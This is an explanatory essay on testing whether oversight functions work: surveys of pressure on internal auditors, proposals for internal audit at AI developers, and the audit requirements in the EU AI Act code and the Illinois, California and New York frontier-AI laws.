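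A tester can replace some of the invented figures with rough measurements. To estimate how often reviewers notice errors, the board can approve a test in which someone plants errors in copies of review files and reveals them before any real decision. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones.

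A tester can survey staff anonymously about how many serious concerns they had in the past year and how many they raised. The tester can then check how many of the reviewers' written objections appear in the papers that the decision-maker received. If reviewers sent 30 objections and 27 appear, 90% reached the decision-maker. The share of those 27 that changed the decision is a rough measure of how often the oversight function prevails, although some objections will have deserved to fail.

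The reporting channel needs its own test. The Justice Department suggests that companies track a hotline report from start to finish. This shows how long the report waits, who reads it and whether it reaches someone who can act on it.

### Pressure to change the findings

These tests rely on records, and someone may have leaned on the people who wrote them. Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, then a partner at Deloitte, examined this problem in *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), a study for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. They surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

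- 54.7% had received an instruction to omit or modify an important finding at least once.
- 49.0% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5% had received an instruction to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

An audit that never took place is a particular problem for a tester because it leaves no finding to compare with the final report. The best evidence would be a risky area dropped from the audit plan without a written reason.

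The percentages could overstate how common pressure is if heads of audit who had experienced it were more likely to reply. Slides by Miller describe the research as 23 interviews, a focus group and a "flash survey", and give no response rate. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 heads of audit received the survey and 600 of them had been told to change a finding. If 273 of those 600 and 227 of the other 1,400 replied, the survey would report 55% when the true rate was 30%. The survey also counts anything that happened at least once, so it does not show how often such instructions come in a typical year. Nor does it show how many auditors obeyed.

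A larger survey from early 2015 found less pressure. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that 23% of about 10,000 internal auditors around the world had been told to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding at some point in their careers, and 11% preferred not to answer. Among heads of audit, 29% said yes and 5% declined to answer. Rittenberg thinks these results corroborate the earlier study. They confirm that the problem is widespread, but even if everyone who declined had experienced pressure, the figure for heads of audit would be 34%, far below the earlier study's 55%.

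Differences in wording, geography and who chose to reply could explain the gap. The institute distributed the larger survey through mailing lists, websites and social media, so its respondents were not a random sample either. Both surveys are more than ten years old. They are good evidence that pressure on auditors is common enough to test for, but they are not a reliable measure of the exact rate today.

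In the larger survey, 38% of the heads of audit who had experienced pressure said it came from the chief executive, 25% from operations managers and 24% from the finance chief. Twelve percent named the board and 6% the audit committee, so a reporting line to directors does not remove every source of pressure. Junior auditors most often named their own department. Rittenberg suggests that some of them had raised trivial issues or explained them badly, and a good supervisor would correct that. But a tester who interviewed only the head of audit could miss a department that censors itself.

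When asked what had happened after auditors stood their ground, 33% of survey respondents mentioned exclusion from meetings and 18% mentioned lost opportunities, while only 1% mentioned a pay cut and 1% a demotion. Records of pay and departures would therefore miss most retaliation. A tester should also compare who was invited to important meetings before and after a dispute. One head of audit in Miller's examples reported an issue to the board against an executive's wishes and was then left out of key executive meetings. In another, a chief executive followed a lawyer's advice and refused to meet the head of audit, so as to avoid knowing about a problem.

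The most direct check is to compare the first draft of a finding with the final version, and ask who requested each change and what evidence they offered. Some changes are legitimate, since managers may know facts that the auditor missed. For example, a manager may supply new test results that justify lowering a rating from "high risk" to "moderate risk". The tester should ask more questions if the rating changed after a phone call and nobody can remember why.

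### Internal audit at AI developers

The results of a single outside inspection go out of date, so someone has to repeat these tests. In many industries internal auditors do this, and Schuett argues that AI developers should employ them too. Judging by public information, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function at the time. Developers that list their shares will probably set one up, because it is standard at listed companies. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and a developer's audit team could do the same and never review a safety evaluation, so an outsider should ask what the audit plan covers.

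Schuett describes several useful jobs for an internal audit team. The people who develop a model often also run its safety evaluations during training, and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could attend safety meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its own framework in practice or only complies formally. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, since they are independent of management but have access to confidential information.

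Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels.

| Level | Example of a question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should? | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | High; needs scarce AI safety specialists |
| System | Would monitoring detect misuse, and could staff contain it? | More slowly | Medium; ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of it |
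| Governance | Did the right people approve the launch, with the right information? | Slowest | Low; mostly interviews and documents |

Governance audits are cheap, but they can give a false sense of security if nobody checks the technology. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it had left known software weaknesses unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

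An in-house audit team knows the company and can work with secret material on the company's own secure systems, but outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it has to learn how the company works, and the company has to share sensitive information with it. In a third option, co-sourcing, a permanent internal head of audit brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues think this gives the best balance. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

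Co-sourcing seems the best choice for an AI developer, provided the specialists do not depend on the executives whose work they check. The board or the head of audit should choose them, and their firm should not also sell consulting to the developer. Auditors who come from the developer's own safety teams need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped design. In a small field, this may rule out the best-qualified person for an audit, which is another reason to have outsiders available.

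Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year. According to Gomez and colleagues, major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer on that schedule could release three between annual audits. A rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks, can deal with an unexpected problem, but automated checks are better for controls that should always be on. A daily check would probably have caught Anthropic's inactive bioweapon filters within days. Someone also has to audit the automated checks, because a broken check that reports no problems can make a system look safe.

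Auditors can confirm from policies that a control exists, but to learn whether it works they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs. A developer has good reason to restrict access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. The developer can still let auditors work in a secure room or under time limits, as OpenAI did when it gave the evaluator Apollo Research limited access to the private reasoning of two models. If auditors still cannot see enough, their report should state that it offers only limited assurance.

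The main objection to internal audit is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that a rushed release can also hurt the company, as when Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This reply is only partly convincing, because investors were reacting to a public mistake, whereas a safety flaw may stay hidden for years while the company profits from the early release. A better defence is that most audits need not delay a launch, since auditors can examine last quarter's decisions while the company works on the next product.

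Senior managers may also capture the auditors through informal influence, and the surveys on pressure suggest that the danger is serious. Schuett recommends adding outside auditors and other external checks. Another problem is that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests that developers hire auditors and teach them about AI, and also train AI governance specialists to audit. Governance and system audits rely more on established methods, so they could begin before those people are fully trained.

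Internal audit can become decoupled like any other oversight function, so the six records apply to it too. The most useful is probably the list of late findings. If auditors report the same weakness three years running, the company has paid for the audits without acting on that finding.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and they can meet some of these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires companies that follow it to write a safety framework describing, among other things, how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing severe risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 of the code also requires each company to make someone responsible for checking whether these processes are adequate, and to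 report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can use internal auditors, outsiders or both for this check.

A company that does not sign the code still has to comply with the Act in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could take enforcement action from August 2, 2026, such as requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

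Three US states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law largely tracks the other two, which require developers to adopt and publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. In Illinois, a large developer's framework must address internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, among other subjects, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

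Illinois went further by requiring audits. Advocates had wanted the same in California and New York, but the provision was dropped from both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's independence and experience, which DLA Piper (2026) summarises.

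Published summaries give different dates for when the duty to have a framework begins in Illinois. MultiState expects most of the law to apply from January 2027, with only the audits delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of both the framework and audit duties in January 2028. Developers planning compliance should check the statute.

Other governments may follow Illinois. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea.

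Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Illinois law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The audits could give an outsider access to the kind of records a tester needs. But the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, and the developer writes the framework. If the framework makes the safety team purely advisory, the chief executive can override every objection and the developer will still comply. Anthropic's annual review of its procedures has a similar limit.

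Auditing developers against their own promises may reward vagueness. A developer can fail an audit for not giving its safety team the ten working days it promised for each review, but it almost certainly can't fail on that point if it promised only "appropriate" time. A regulator or a large customer could ask developers to include a few measurable promises in their frameworks, such as a minimum notice period, a written answer to every objection and a deadline for serious findings. The auditor would then have to check these every year.
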